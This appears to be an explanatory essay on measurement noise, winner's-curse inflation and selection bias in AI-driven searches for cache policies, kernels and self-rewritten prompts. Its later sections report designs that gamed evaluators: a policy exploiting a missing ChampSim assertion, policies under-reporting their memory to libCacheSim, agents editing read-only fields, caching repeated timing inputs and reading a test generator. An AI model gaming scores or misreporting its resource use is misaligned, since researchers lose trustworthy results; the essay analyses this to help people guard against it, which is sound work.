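A busy server slows a simulation but does not change the simulated IPC, which is calculated from simulated cycles. When the score is the running time of real code, however, other programs, processor temperature and the placement of data in memory can all affect it. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-evaluation of four code-optimisation benchmarks. Researchers timed programs labelled "performant" 30 times each and found that only 6.11% were significantly faster than the standard version.

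### The paired comparison

The two policies ran on the same traces, so it makes sense to compare them trace by trace. IPC can differ several-fold between programs, and that variation would hide a 1% gain if we compared the average IPC of two separate groups of programs. Comparing the policies on each trace removes that variation because each program serves as its own baseline.

Let *d* be the percentage gain of the new policy over the old one on a single workload. Across *n* workloads these gains have a mean, *d̄*, and a standard deviation, *s*, which describes how far a typical workload's gain lies from the mean. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean gain is

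*d̄* ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

where *t* is a constant that depends on the number of workloads and is 2.10 for 19 of them. If the workloads were a random sample, intervals calculated this way would contain the true average gain 95% of the time.

*ArchAgent* charts the gain on each workload but does not list the values, so the spread here is an assumption. If *s* is 2%, the margin is 2.10 × 2% / √19, or about 1.0%. The interval for the 0.9% gain then runs from just below zero to 1.9%, so the data do not quite rule out that Policy31 is no better than Mockingjay. With a smaller spread, the interval could lie entirely above zero.

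| Assumed spread across workloads | Interval for the 0.9% gain | Interval for the 0.7% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% to 1.4% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| 2% | −0.1% to 1.9% | −0.3% to 1.7% |
| 3% | −0.5% to 2.3% | −0.7% to 2.1% |

The 0.9% gain is larger than the noise only if the spread across workloads is below about 1.9%. Gupta and colleagues describe Policy31's results as free of significant outliers, which suggests a modest spread. But when they tuned the policy's settings separately for each workload, one workload ran 8.1% faster than with the earlier best policy, while others improved little. The gains on each of the 19 workloads would show whether the spread is small enough, and publishing them would take only a few lines.

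Even if the interval includes zero, the best estimate of the gain is still 0.9%, and the true figure could as easily be 1.8% as zero. Policy31 won both with and without prefetching, but this adds little evidence because both tests used the same 19 workloads, so any chance effect of the selection would influence both. The evidence for the paper's breakdown of the gain is weaker than the evidence for the total. Gupta and colleagues credit two of the four new mechanisms with 0.8 percentage points, which leaves about 0.1 points for the other two. That is far too small a gain to establish with 19 workloads unless the results vary very little between them.

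Adding workloads narrows the interval slowly. With a 2% spread, a study would need about 40 workloads for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.9%. The number rises with the square of the spread and falls with the square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many workloads. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives similar figures for comparing two AI agents. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 8 runs per agent if the standard deviation of each agent's scores is 0.7 points, and 36 if it is 1.5 points.

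The formula also assumes that the workloads are a random sample from a larger population, which benchmark suites are not. A committee chose the SPEC programs, Gupta and colleagues kept only the memory-intensive ones, and architects have spent years refining policies on them. Nobody knows exactly which population such a set represents, so for claims about programs in general, the interval is better treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

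Counting each trace as a separate program makes the interval too narrow. The 213 traces in *Agentic Architect* come from only 57 workloads, and 72 of the traces come from Ligra, a set of graph-processing programs. If traces from the same program behaved identically, the real sample size would be closer to 57, and the interval would be almost twice as wide as the formula gives for 213. A simple remedy is to average the results from each program's traces before comparing the policies.

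Finally, a search selected Policy31 from many candidates using the same workloads, which tends to inflate the gain. The interval does not cover this inflation because the calculation assumes the design was chosen before anyone looked at the results.

### Short runs for the search, long runs for the test

Simulation time limits how far researchers can reduce these errors. The championship rules call for a billion instructions per trace, which can take over 12 hours to simulate, and four-core simulations often take two to four days. ChampSim runs on a single thread, so extra processor cores do not speed up a simulation. It also cannot save its progress, so Gupta and colleagues had to restart multi-day runs from the beginning when a server went down for maintenance.

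They therefore ran each workload for 50 to 100 million instructions during the search, so that every simulation finished within an hour. Different traces and candidates can run in parallel, but a design that builds on an earlier one has to wait for its score. In 18 days, one-hour evaluations allow a chain of about 430 successive designs, while 12-hour evaluations would allow only 36.

Kypriotis and colleagues do not report how many of the short-run results failed to carry over to the long runs, or by how much, but they do describe one case. On a trace from cactuBSSN, a physics program in SPEC 2017, the choice of replacement policy affected performance in the 200-million-instruction runs used for searching, but not in the billion-instruction test. The researchers removed the trace from the search, where it would have rewarded candidates for an advantage that does not exist in the longer run.

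By contrast, *CACHEFORGE* (2026), another search for cache policies, found that its policies ranked the same at 100 million instructions as at a billion. The two findings are compatible, because short runs may be good enough to rank candidates that differ by several per cent but not to separate two that differ by half a per cent. Short runs are a reasonable way to guide a search, provided the reported gain comes from the long runs.

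Gupta and colleagues say they kept the search runs short partly to avoid overfitting. The runs cover at most a tenth of the billion instructions in the final test, so the policy was not tuned on most of the test's code and data, which offers some protection. But the final test uses the same 19 workloads, so it doesn't show how the gain would change with a different selection of programs.

### Measuring the noise before crediting a gain

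Researchers can avoid arguing about each small gain by measuring the noise at the start and setting a threshold. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built this into an agent that develops spacecraft controllers. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, adjusts the training settings of a neural network that steers a simulated spacecraft towards a target. The score is the average distance from the target at the end of the flight, so lower is better. Training starts from random values, so the same settings produce a different score with each random seed.

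The program first trains the unmodified baseline with several seeds, ten in the reported experiments, and records the mean score, μ₀, and the standard deviation, σ. When the search ends, it retrains the leading designs with fresh seeds and computes a new mean, μ_R, for each. It accepts a design only if

*D* × (μ_R − μ₀) ≥ 2σ

where *D* is +1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are better. The design must also satisfy any safety constraint on every fresh seed. Jain and Linares applied the rule to a simple rendezvous and to a docking task in which the spacecraft has to fly around a forbidden zone.

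| Task | Baseline, ten seeds | Best single run in the search | Accepted design, ten fresh seeds | Gain in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous (metres) | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 0.094 | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 15.0 |
| Docking (penalised distance) | 8.45 ± 1.55 | 0.33 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 5.2 |

Retesting on the ten fresh seeds changed which design won the docking task. The network that had produced the best single run averaged 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network averaged 0.38 and varied much less, so it ranked first. A report based on the best run would have recommended the less reliable controller.

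These gains were large enough to pass almost any rule, but the same threshold suits small gains poorly. It depends on the variation of a single run, which does not shrink as seeds are added, so a true gain of one σ would normally fail even if it were measured precisely with a thousand seeds. If a 2% spread across workloads replaced σ, the threshold would be 4%, which is more than new cache policies usually achieve. The confidence interval is the better test for such small gains because it narrows as data accumulate.

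Applying the rule unchanged to a deterministic simulator would cause the opposite problem, because σ would be zero and any improvement would pass. To measure noise, a cache study would have to vary something that should not matter, such as which part of each program it simulates.

Some systems also apply a noise threshold during the search. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents builds on a shared best design. The system accepts gains above 2σ immediately but reruns smaller ones with another seed to confirm them. It does this because a false improvement becomes the baseline for everything after it, a problem the paper calls "champion pollution". *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) also finds that such errors compound from round to round.

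### Comparing a system with itself

Jain and Linares ran their agent only once on each task, so their ten seeds show how reliable the final controller is but not whether another search would have found one as good. An A/A study measures how much results vary between searches. Researchers run the same system repeatedly under identical conditions, so any difference between the runs must be noise.

Budanaz and colleagues built a benchmark for agents that rewrite kernels, small pieces of performance-critical code, to make them run faster on real hardware. To account for timing noise in the reported experiments, they timed each answer and its baseline five times on each of four hidden inputs. They then used a statistical test to check whether one program's times were consistently lower than the other's. If the difference was unclear, they counted the speedup on that input as exactly 1, meaning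 no speedup. This happened for 215 of 8,764 correct results.

In the A/A study, two open-weight models received the same four kernels 20 times each, first at the default temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) and then at zero. On one kernel, which searches for a pattern in a string, Qwen3.8-27B's speedups at the default temperature ranged from 0.51, about half the baseline's speed, to almost 100.

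The 20 runs had used different algorithms. Five used the textbook method, with a median speedup of 0.90. Four others used a lookup table that handles several symbols at once and split the work across threads, with a median of 79. Setting the temperature to zero narrowed Qwen's range to between 1.8 and 11, but on the same kernel it widened the range of the other model, OSS-120B, whose best result rose from 11 to 70. Lowering the temperature therefore does not reliably remove the noise.

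From these repeats, Budanaz and colleagues calculated the smallest difference that a comparison of two set-ups can reliably detect when each runs once per kernel:

smallest detectable ratio = exp(2.8 × √2 × σ / √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of kernels and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup, which makes a doubling and a halving count equally. The √2 accounts for variation in both set-ups, and the 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 40 kernels, the smallest detectable ratio is 1.3 for OSS-120B, whose σ was 0.41, and 2.0 for Qwen, whose σ was 1.09. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 290 kernels even for OSS-120B. When the researchers tested changes such as new tools and instructions, only 6 of 48 comparisons showed a significant effect on speed.

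This noise weakens claims about agents more than claims about the designs they produce. If an agent writes a string search that runs 100 times faster, anyone can confirm the speedup by timing the program again. But a single run of the agent cannot show that it is better than its rivals or that a new prompt helped. The same problem affects comparisons between search frameworks, such as the Berkeley group's, which used three runs per task.

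A stable total score can hide noise in the results on individual tasks. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes running one unchanged system three times on 51 tasks. It completed 30, 30 and 31 of them, but 20 tasks changed between success and failure from run to run. From these reversals, the researchers estimated that a single run on 33 of the tasks could reliably detect only gains of at least about 25 percentage points, and three runs only gains of at least about 14. During the search, they nevertheless kept any change that let the system pass at least three more validation episodes without adding unsafe ones, a test that a useless change would pass about 28% of the time. They accepted that risk because their published claims rest on separate held-out tasks.

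## How much does picking the best of many candidates inflate its score?

If a useless change has a 28% chance of passing a test, there is a 96% chance that at least one of ten such changes will pass. A search that keeps its top scorer has a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The top score tends to go to a candidate that was lucky as well as good, so it overstates that candidate's quality even if the evaluator scores every candidate without bias.

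### Why the top score is too high

Write each candidate's score as

*S* = *q* + *e*

where *q* is its true quality and *e* is an error that averages zero for any candidate chosen in advance. In a deterministic cache simulation, *q* might be the average speedup over all the programs the cache will serve, and *e* the difference that comes from testing on one particular set of traces.

Let *w* be the candidate with the highest score and *b* the one with the highest true quality. The winner scored at least as high as *b*. Nobody picked *b* for its score, so on average that score equals its quality, and by definition no candidate has higher quality than *b*. Therefore

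average of *S_w* ≥ average of *S_b* = *q_b* ≥ average of *q_w*

On average, the winner's score is at least as high as its quality, and it is higher whenever luck can affect which candidate wins. The difference is the winner's average error.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in business decisions. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the option that looks best is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The overestimate shrinks if the options really differ. For options one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from 0.22 after finding a mistake in their simulation model.

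### A thousand equally good candidates

Suppose a search tests 1,000 cache policies that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each measured gain has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3%. Averaging over 19 workloads would produce an error of that size if a policy's gain had a standard deviation of about 1.3% across workloads.

The winner's expected error is the expected maximum of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution. No simple formula gives it exactly, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* provides a table for small numbers of draws and approximations for larger ones.

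| Candidates | Winner's expected error, in standard deviations | Apparent gain if the standard deviation is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97% |
| 12,000 | 3.9 | 1.2% |

The best of the 1,000 candidates seems almost 1% better than the baseline, although none of them is better. The last row uses the number of candidates that Gonzalez and colleagues tried in ArchAgent v2. Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a rough count is enough to estimate it. The size of the error matters more, because halving it halves the inflation.

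Gupta and colleagues reported a single-core gain of 0.9% for Policy31, which is about as large as the gain that luck alone produces in this example. A gain of this size therefore needs more support than a winning score. Their result is not necessarily due to luck, since the 0.3% is an assumption and their longer final runs would remove some of the luck.

### Related candidates and real differences

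The example assumes independent errors, but candidates in a search are often variants of one design. If the traces happen to suit Mockingjay's approach, they will also suit most policies descended from it. An error that all candidates share cannot help one beat another. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times the independent figure. A correlation of 0.75 would cut the 0.97% to 0.49%. The shared error may still distort a comparison with an unrelated baseline such as LRU, but trying more candidates doesn't increase that distortion.

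Real differences in quality also reduce the inflation. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation *s* and the error has standard deviation σ, then a fraction

*h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + σ²)

of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real, on average, and the rest is luck. The next table keeps the 1,000 candidates and the 0.3% error.

| Spread of true quality, *s* | Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | Real part | Luck |
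|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97% | 0 | 0.97% |
| 0.3% | 1.38% | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| 0.9% | 3.08% | 2.77% | 0.31% |

True quality is unlikely to be this regular in a real search, where many candidates are poor and a few good ones lie close together. If 900 of the 1,000 candidates are too slow to win even with luck and the other 100 are equally good, the inflation from luck falls only to 0.75%. This situation is likely to arise late in a search, when most remaining improvements are small.

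### When a lucky candidate becomes a parent

Inside a search loop, lucky scores affect which designs the model works on next, as well as the final report. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) describes a simple loop modelled on AlphaEvolve. The loop draws parents from the top fifth of the stored candidates, with probability proportional to their scores, and deletes the lowest scorers when the store is full. These steps do not include remeasuring survivors, so a candidate that once scored high by luck keeps that score and continues to produce offspring.

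The effect on the offspring depends on the source of the error. If it came from a random seed, the offspring draw new errors, and the only harm is that the search has used evaluations on an ordinary design. If it came from the traces, the offspring inherit much of it, because similar code runs on the same traces. The search can then accumulate changes that help only on those traces.

*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports signs of this problem in a search over small code-writing pipelines. The search scored each pipeline once per round on 25 programming problems, so one lucky answer could raise its score by four percentage points. The pipeline that did best in later testing came from a search with a top score of 76%, while a search with a top score of 82% produced a weaker one. The two searches used different samples of problems, however, so luck may not fully explain this result. Scores also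 fell by 5% to 7% when the researchers averaged five runs instead of using one, but this happened to hand-designed pipelines as well as the one from the search.

### The inflation in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation directly in language models that rewrite their own instructions. A Qwen model starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, it sees four of its mistakes and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current version.

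After 20 rounds, Hu and Tang compared the final score on the selection set with accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, and school mathematics. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main study and ran each condition eight times. Figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 questions | Final score too high by | Real gain, 256 questions | Final score too high by |
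|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, 1.5 billion parameters | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| Question types, 7 billion | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| Bank messages, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

On the bank messages, loops with 16 questions reported an average improvement of 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly.

In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every proposed rewrite on the held-out questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. When they simulated selection with 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the best rewrite's lead over its round's average was real. A noise model with shared and individual errors, like the one above, predicted these fractions well. It also predicted that rewrites adopted in the first round of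 the 16-question loops would overstate their gains by 9.0 points on average, and the observed average was 9.1. The match was this close partly because prediction errors, which reached several points on some tasks, cancelled out.

The open-source search program GEPA shows the same inflation in the validation scores it uses to choose programs. With 16 validation questions and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, those scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on question types, but the real gain was 19.2. On the bank messages, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from a program it had already optimised, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. GEPA's developers use separate test sets for their published results.

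Reusing the selection set also caused what Hu and Tang call lock-in. Once a version with a lucky score is in place, later rewrites have to beat that inflated score. In runs with 256 questions, the share of rewrites that appeared to be improvements fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that did better on the held-out questions fell only from 50% to 16%. The loop may have rejected real improvements, but most of the late improvements were too small to distinguish from no gain.

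Drawing new questions every round removes lock-in, but it didn't help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. With new questions, the loop adopted twice as many changes and ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3, though the comparison had only three runs per condition. When most proposals are harmful, an inflated score to beat may offer some protection against adopting them.

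These experiments use short instructions and right-or-wrong answers, so the amount of inflation does not carry over to cache policies. A score based on 16 questions is much noisier than an IPC average over 19 long traces. The same mechanism still applies to a systems search, which also keeps the best of many noisy scores and reuses its workloads.

### Would a stricter rule help?

Most loops use greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the score. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) tested it on small Qwen models. Another model edited their instructions, and the edits were scored on a reused set of 40 questions. When no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes brought no improvement on a separate set, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

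PACE replaces greedy acceptance with a betting test. The test starts with one unit of money and uses only questions that exactly one of the two versions answers correctly. On each question, it bets half its money that the new version answered correctly. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The loop accepts a change only when the money reaches 20 units, which takes at least eight more wins than losses. In a trial with one real improvement hidden among useless edits, PACE accepted only the improvement. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well in that trial.

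The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. In a search with 1,000 useless candidates, up to 50 could still pass on average.

Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with several stricter rules. One was McNemar's test, a standard significance test based on the same kind of disagreement between two versions. Another used pilot runs to estimate how often proposals help, then adopted a rewrite only if its expected real gain was positive. A third, select-then-confirm, chose a rewrite on half the questions and checked it on the other half.

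For single decisions on 16 fresh questions, the pilot-based rule beat greedy acceptance by an average of 0.77 points. Over whole runs with a reused set of 16, it finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically clear. McNemar's test accepted no changes on the bank messages or the mathematics, which prevented both harm and gain. On question types it gave up 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. The damage that Shawn observed under greedy acceptance appeared in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs but not in the main study.

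It therefore seems reasonable to let a search keep uncertain improvements, as long as nobody reports its internal scores as the gain. It is less clear whether to use a larger selection set. A larger set raised the real gain on question types in the main study, but not in GEPA, where a small set allowed about ten times as many candidates on the same budget.

### A good program or a good idea?

Even if a winning program is better than its rivals, the idea behind it may not be good, because programs based on the same idea can vary in quality. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this variation matters in automated machine-learning research.

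The researchers described four ideas for improving a standard classifier, such as filtering out weak input features, and had language models implement each one repeatedly. The main follow-up covered 18 tasks. For each task, they ranked the ideas by the average score of five programs on development data and kept the best program for the top idea. They then compared that program with 12 new implementations of the same idea on separate test data. One set of programs came from a process with only a few model calls, and the other came from a coding agent that could work longer.

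| Process | Gain of the selected program | Average gain of new implementations | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few model calls | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) |
| Coding agent | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |

The figures are in points of accuracy, with penalties for programs that failed or strayed from the idea. The selected code kept its advantage on data not used to select it, so reusing that code was sound. Judging the idea by that program would have been misleading, because new attempts to implement the idea scored much lower on average.

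A few tasks account for most of this difference. The median difference was about 0.03 points for the first process and 0.02 for the second. Among the coding agent's programs that a model judged faithful to the idea, removing one task cut the average difference from 0.33 points to 0.01. The study's four primary tests found no clear evidence that other ways of combining several implementations led to better choices of idea. One of these tests compared the average of five programs with a single program. The evidence supports separating claims about code from claims about ideas, but the usual size of the difference is uncertain.

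In a cache study, then, Policy31 can be fast even if some of its mechanisms don't help. To test whether a counter for frequently used blocks helps in general, researchers would need several independent implementations of it.

### Ways to correct the winner's score

The most reliable correction is to measure the winner again on data that the search did not use. The winner of the 1,000 equal policies appeared to gain 0.97%, but on a new set of traces of the same size it would show a gain of about zero, give or take 0.3%. Retesting several finalists and reporting the best brings back some of the bias, about 0.35% with five equal finalists. The final figure should therefore come from workloads that were not used to choose among them.

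Rerunning a deterministic simulator on the same traces would reproduce the error that inflated the winner's score, and a new random seed may not change the score either. Ning and colleagues found that 69% to 83% of their complete programs scored exactly the same with all three training seeds, although different implementations of an idea often scored differently. Remeasuring a cache policy requires traces from other programs, or at least from other parts of the same programs.

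Scores on held-out workloads also become inflated if researchers keep using the same workloads to choose between versions. Suppose a team tests ten equally good versions on the same held-out traces and reports the best score. With a 0.3% error, the expected inflation is 0.46%, even if the agent never sees the traces. It can be larger if each result guides the next change, because improvements that suit only those traces accumulate. In Hu and Tang's main study, the inflation with 16 reused questions averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. A larger set delays the problem, but researchers still need a new set to get an unbiased score.

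If data are scarce, researchers can split them repeatedly. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set aside a pool of questions that the search had not used. They divided it in two, used one half to weight the finalists and the other to score them, and averaged the results over ten splits. Reporting the top score on the whole pool instead gave figures 1.0 to 3.1 points higher on average, partly because the two methods choose differently among close finalists.

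A small audit removes the bias but leaves considerable noise. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions, which increased the amount of evaluation in a 16-question loop by a tenth. The average overstatement disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average real gain was only 6.2 points, close to the remaining error, so one such audit could not reliably confirm it.

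Shrinking the estimate needs no new measurements. In the second table's middle row, half of the winner's lead is real, so a researcher who knew the two spreads would report half of it. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, proposes such a method, which reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. Hu and Tang estimated the spreads from each loop's own records and cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7. But for greedy loops on individual tasks, the corrected figures still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. Researchers also cannot use these records to detect an error that all the candidates share.

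Requiring a margin rejects many real improvements when gains are small. To keep the chance of a false winner among the 1,000 equal policies at 5%, the margin would have to be about 3.9 standard deviations, or 1.2%. A policy with a true gain of 0.9% would usually fall short of that margin.

Extra tests are more useful when they go to the leading candidates. Ning and colleagues compared two ways of testing four ideas. One tested five programs for each idea, 20 in all. The other started with one program per idea and expanded only the top two ideas to five programs each, 12 in all. For the coding agent, the chosen idea fell short of the best one by 0.27 points with 20 programs, 0.32 with 12 and 0.41 with only the first four. For the process with few model calls, four programs did as well as 20. The analysis was exploratory, with wide uncertainty.

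Finally, a report should give the number of candidates tried, including those in abandoned searches. Readers can then combine this count with the measurement error to estimate how much of the gain could be luck. The estimate is usually too high, because many candidates are near-copies or too weak to compete. A random search with the same budget would give a more direct comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) audited 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, and found that none had run such a comparison or reported how much its results varied between runs on a sealed test set.

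## What happens when a design exploits a mistake in the simulator?

Testing on new workloads can expose a design that won by chance, but it helps much less when the design's advantage comes from a mistake in the simulator. The mistake affects every trace, so the false gain keeps reappearing, and more tests in the same simulator only make the gain look more certain. Such a design is a simulator exploit, which Gupta and colleagues call a "simulator escape".

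### The writes that vanished

Early experiments with ArchAgent produced a cache policy, Policy12, that appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% without prefetching and 4% with it. The result looked very good but not implausible compared with the usual winning margins, although it was more than four times the valid gain of Policy31.

The fault lay in how ChampSim handles writes. When a program changes data, the new value goes first into a small cache next to the processor core, and main memory still holds the old value. When the small cache fills up, it passes the changed block to the last-level cache, which must either keep the block or send it on to main memory. If the program has only read a block, a policy can also leave it out of the cache, which architects call bypassing. This is safe because main memory has an identical copy. Bypassing a changed block is safe only if something forwards the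 new value to memory.

ChampSim's last-level cache does not support bypassing writes. Whenever Policy12 bypassed a write, the block disappeared from the simulated system. This raised the measured speed because the cache did not have to evict another block that might have been useful, and main memory had fewer writes to handle.

On a real chip, the program would later read the old value and crash or compute a wrong answer. Neither can happen in ChampSim because its traces contain addresses but no values, so the simulated caches hold labels but no data. If the program needs the lost block again, ChampSim fetches the address from simulated memory, adds the usual delay and continues.

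ChampSim's code forbids bypassed writes with an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Compilers can leave assertions out to make a program faster, and this one was missing from the optimised build, which Gupta and colleagues needed for speed. They write that they had no other way to detect the problem, because a trace-driven simulator has no definition of a correct computation.

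Policy12 ran in an unmodified copy of ChampSim, so preventing the agent from editing the evaluator would not have helped. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ArchEval's locked simulators have the same limitation, because agents can still exploit a mismatch between the intended goal and the score. A gain measured again on new traces with a locked evaluator can still be false if that evaluator has the same fault as the first.

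### Cache policies that misstated their own size

In *VULCAN* (2027, first posted in December 2025), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues checked how often policies written by a language model break a simulator's rules. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write eviction policies for libCacheSim, a simulator of software caches, and tested them on ten traces of storage requests. The baseline was FIFO ("first in, first out"), which evicts whatever has been in the cache longest.

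In one experiment, a simple evolutionary loop ran for fifty rounds, writing cache policies for the simulator libCacheSim. Each policy must declare how many bytes of bookkeeping it keeps per cached object, and the simulator uses that number to decide whether another object fits. Several policies, including the best-scoring one, declared 16 bytes but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let their caches hold more objects than they had room for, which raised the hit rate. The paper's main text says "several", but its appendix says that all fifty policies under-reported their bookkeeping.

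The advantage is larger for smaller objects. With 24 undeclared bytes per object, a cache full of 4,096-byte objects would hold about 0.6% too many, while one full of 200-byte objects would hold 11% too many. After the researchers corrected the declarations by hand, the best policy still beat FIFO by 1.2% to 13.7%, depending on the trace, so the search had found something useful. It is unclear how much the exploit had added, because the appendix gives a range of 3% to 5.1% for the uncorrected policies, which conflicts with the main text.

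In another experiment, the coding agent Claude Code could explore and edit the simulator's code while it worked. None of its ten policies used the memory loophole, but four changed internal values that a policy is only supposed to read. The best policy stored the current time in a field that libCacheSim maintains for each object, overwriting its value. Breaking this rule does not necessarily raise the score. One policy also compiled, ran and scored well despite a serious memory error in a function for deleting objects, which the tests never called.

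Dwivedula and colleagues then gave the model much less freedom. Trusted code picked eight eviction candidates using either LRU or FIFO, and the model wrote only the function that chose among them. The violations stopped, but most of the gains disappeared. The best policy built on LRU had 0.05% to 7.76% fewer misses than FIFO, close to plain LRU's 0.04% to 7.53%.

As a compromise, the paper's own system, Vulcan, lets the model write only part of the code. Developers write the code that stores and deletes objects and keeps statistics such as moving averages. The model chooses which statistics to use and writes a function that scores each object or computes a single number. It must use a restricted language without pointers, memory allocation or unlimited loops, so the function cannot corrupt memory or run forever.

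On the spot-instance task, savings are measured relative to a simple greedy scheduler. A search within these limits found a scheduler that saved 1.7 times as much as one from an unrestricted search with the same budget, and 4.9 times as much as Uniform Progress, the human-designed baseline. Without the ready-made statistics, the savings fell by more than half. A narrow interface can therefore produce strong designs, but only if its developers anticipate what information a good design will need.

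If the interface only let a policy rank the blocks already in the cache, the policy would always have to evict one of them. That would make ArchAgent's Policy12 impossible, but it would also rule out legitimate bypassing, which ArchAgent's Policy31 partly depends on for its gain.

### Who counts the storage?

Memory budgets are a recurring weak point because a simulator can run a design without accounting for the storage it would need in hardware. Extra storage usually helps a policy by letting it record more of the program's past behavior, but every bit takes up area on a chip.

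The size of a C++ program is a poor guide to the size of the hardware it describes. Policy31 keeps a two-bit counter for each of the cache's 32,768 blocks, which takes 8 KB on a chip. If the code gave each counter a whole byte, the same design would take 32 KB in the simulator. The opposite error is also possible, because a C++ list can keep growing during a run, while a table on a chip has a fixed size. ArchAgent's 48 KB limit was stated only in the prompt, which the models sometimes failed to follow. Gupta and colleagues inspected the designs by hand because they found no practical way to automate the check.

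For ArchAgent v2, Gonzalez and colleagues added a function to each prefetcher that returns its size in bytes. The evaluator rejects a design if the reported size exceeds the championship limit of 32 KB for the first-level cache, 128 KB for the second or 256 KB for the last. But the language model that changes the prefetcher also updates the function. If it adds a 4 KB table and omits it from the reported size, those 4 KB don't count toward the limit. According to the prompt, the system will reject false reports, but the automatic check compares the reported size only with the limit, not with the code.

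Gonzalez and colleagues report that the agent kept the size functions accurate. They had other language models review the updates, and they checked the final design by hand. The first-level prefetcher used 31.1 of its 32 KB, so there was little room for error. The paper lists each table's dimensions, so readers can redo most of the arithmetic. The first-level and last-level totals are correct, but the dimensions listed for the largest second-level table multiply to only 180 bytes, against a stated 99 KB. The list seems to leave out a factor such as the number of rows.

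ArchEval instead counts a design's storage independently. In one cache task, which limits a policy to 256 bytes, a separate program reads the submitted code, adds up the hardware bits its fields represent, and rejects any memory that could grow during the run. The cache has 2,048 sets of 16 blocks, so the budget allows one bit per set. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite calculated this and submitted a design of exactly 256 bytes, which passed the check but ran 5.5% slower than LRU. LRU normally needs about four bits per block, or 16 KB for this cache, so the baseline would itself exceed the limit.

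An independent count is the stronger safeguard because it doesn't matter whether the agent has miscounted or lied, but it can also reject acceptable designs. For example, Policy31's code packs its counters four to a byte but stores them in a C++ vector, a container that can grow. A checker like ArchEval's would probably reject the code until someone rewrote that part.

Agents break limits often enough to make checking worthwhile. In ArchEval, between 47% and 90% of submissions, depending on the agent and setting, respected the hard limits, which covered area, accuracy, file format and storage.

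### The same problem on real hardware

Running a design on a real machine removes the simulator's mistakes, but the test program that feeds it inputs and times it can have flaws too. Budanaz and colleagues relaxed some of the protections in HPCAgent-Bench to see what agents would do. In one task, which was to add up the numbers in an array, the relaxed test timed each program repeatedly on the same input. One agent's program saved its result and returned it when the input was repeated. It appeared to run 5,309 times faster than the baseline, and on new inputs it was still 20 times faster. The normal protocol prevents this exploit by switching between several secret inputs during timing.

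New test inputs expose a flawed design only if they break the pattern it relies on. In another task, a program had to find the first number in an array above a given threshold. The test generator always placed the only such number between 40% and 70% of the way through the array, although the task did not require this. The agents could read the generator, and twelve final answers searched that stretch first. These answers were correct on every array the generator could produce, so testing them on more of its arrays would not have revealed the problem. Budanaz and colleagues then wrote a second generator, hidden from the agents, that always included an earlier match. On its arrays, 33 of 84 answers failed because they missed that match. A cache study could have the same problem if its held-out traces all share some quirk of the tool that recorded them.

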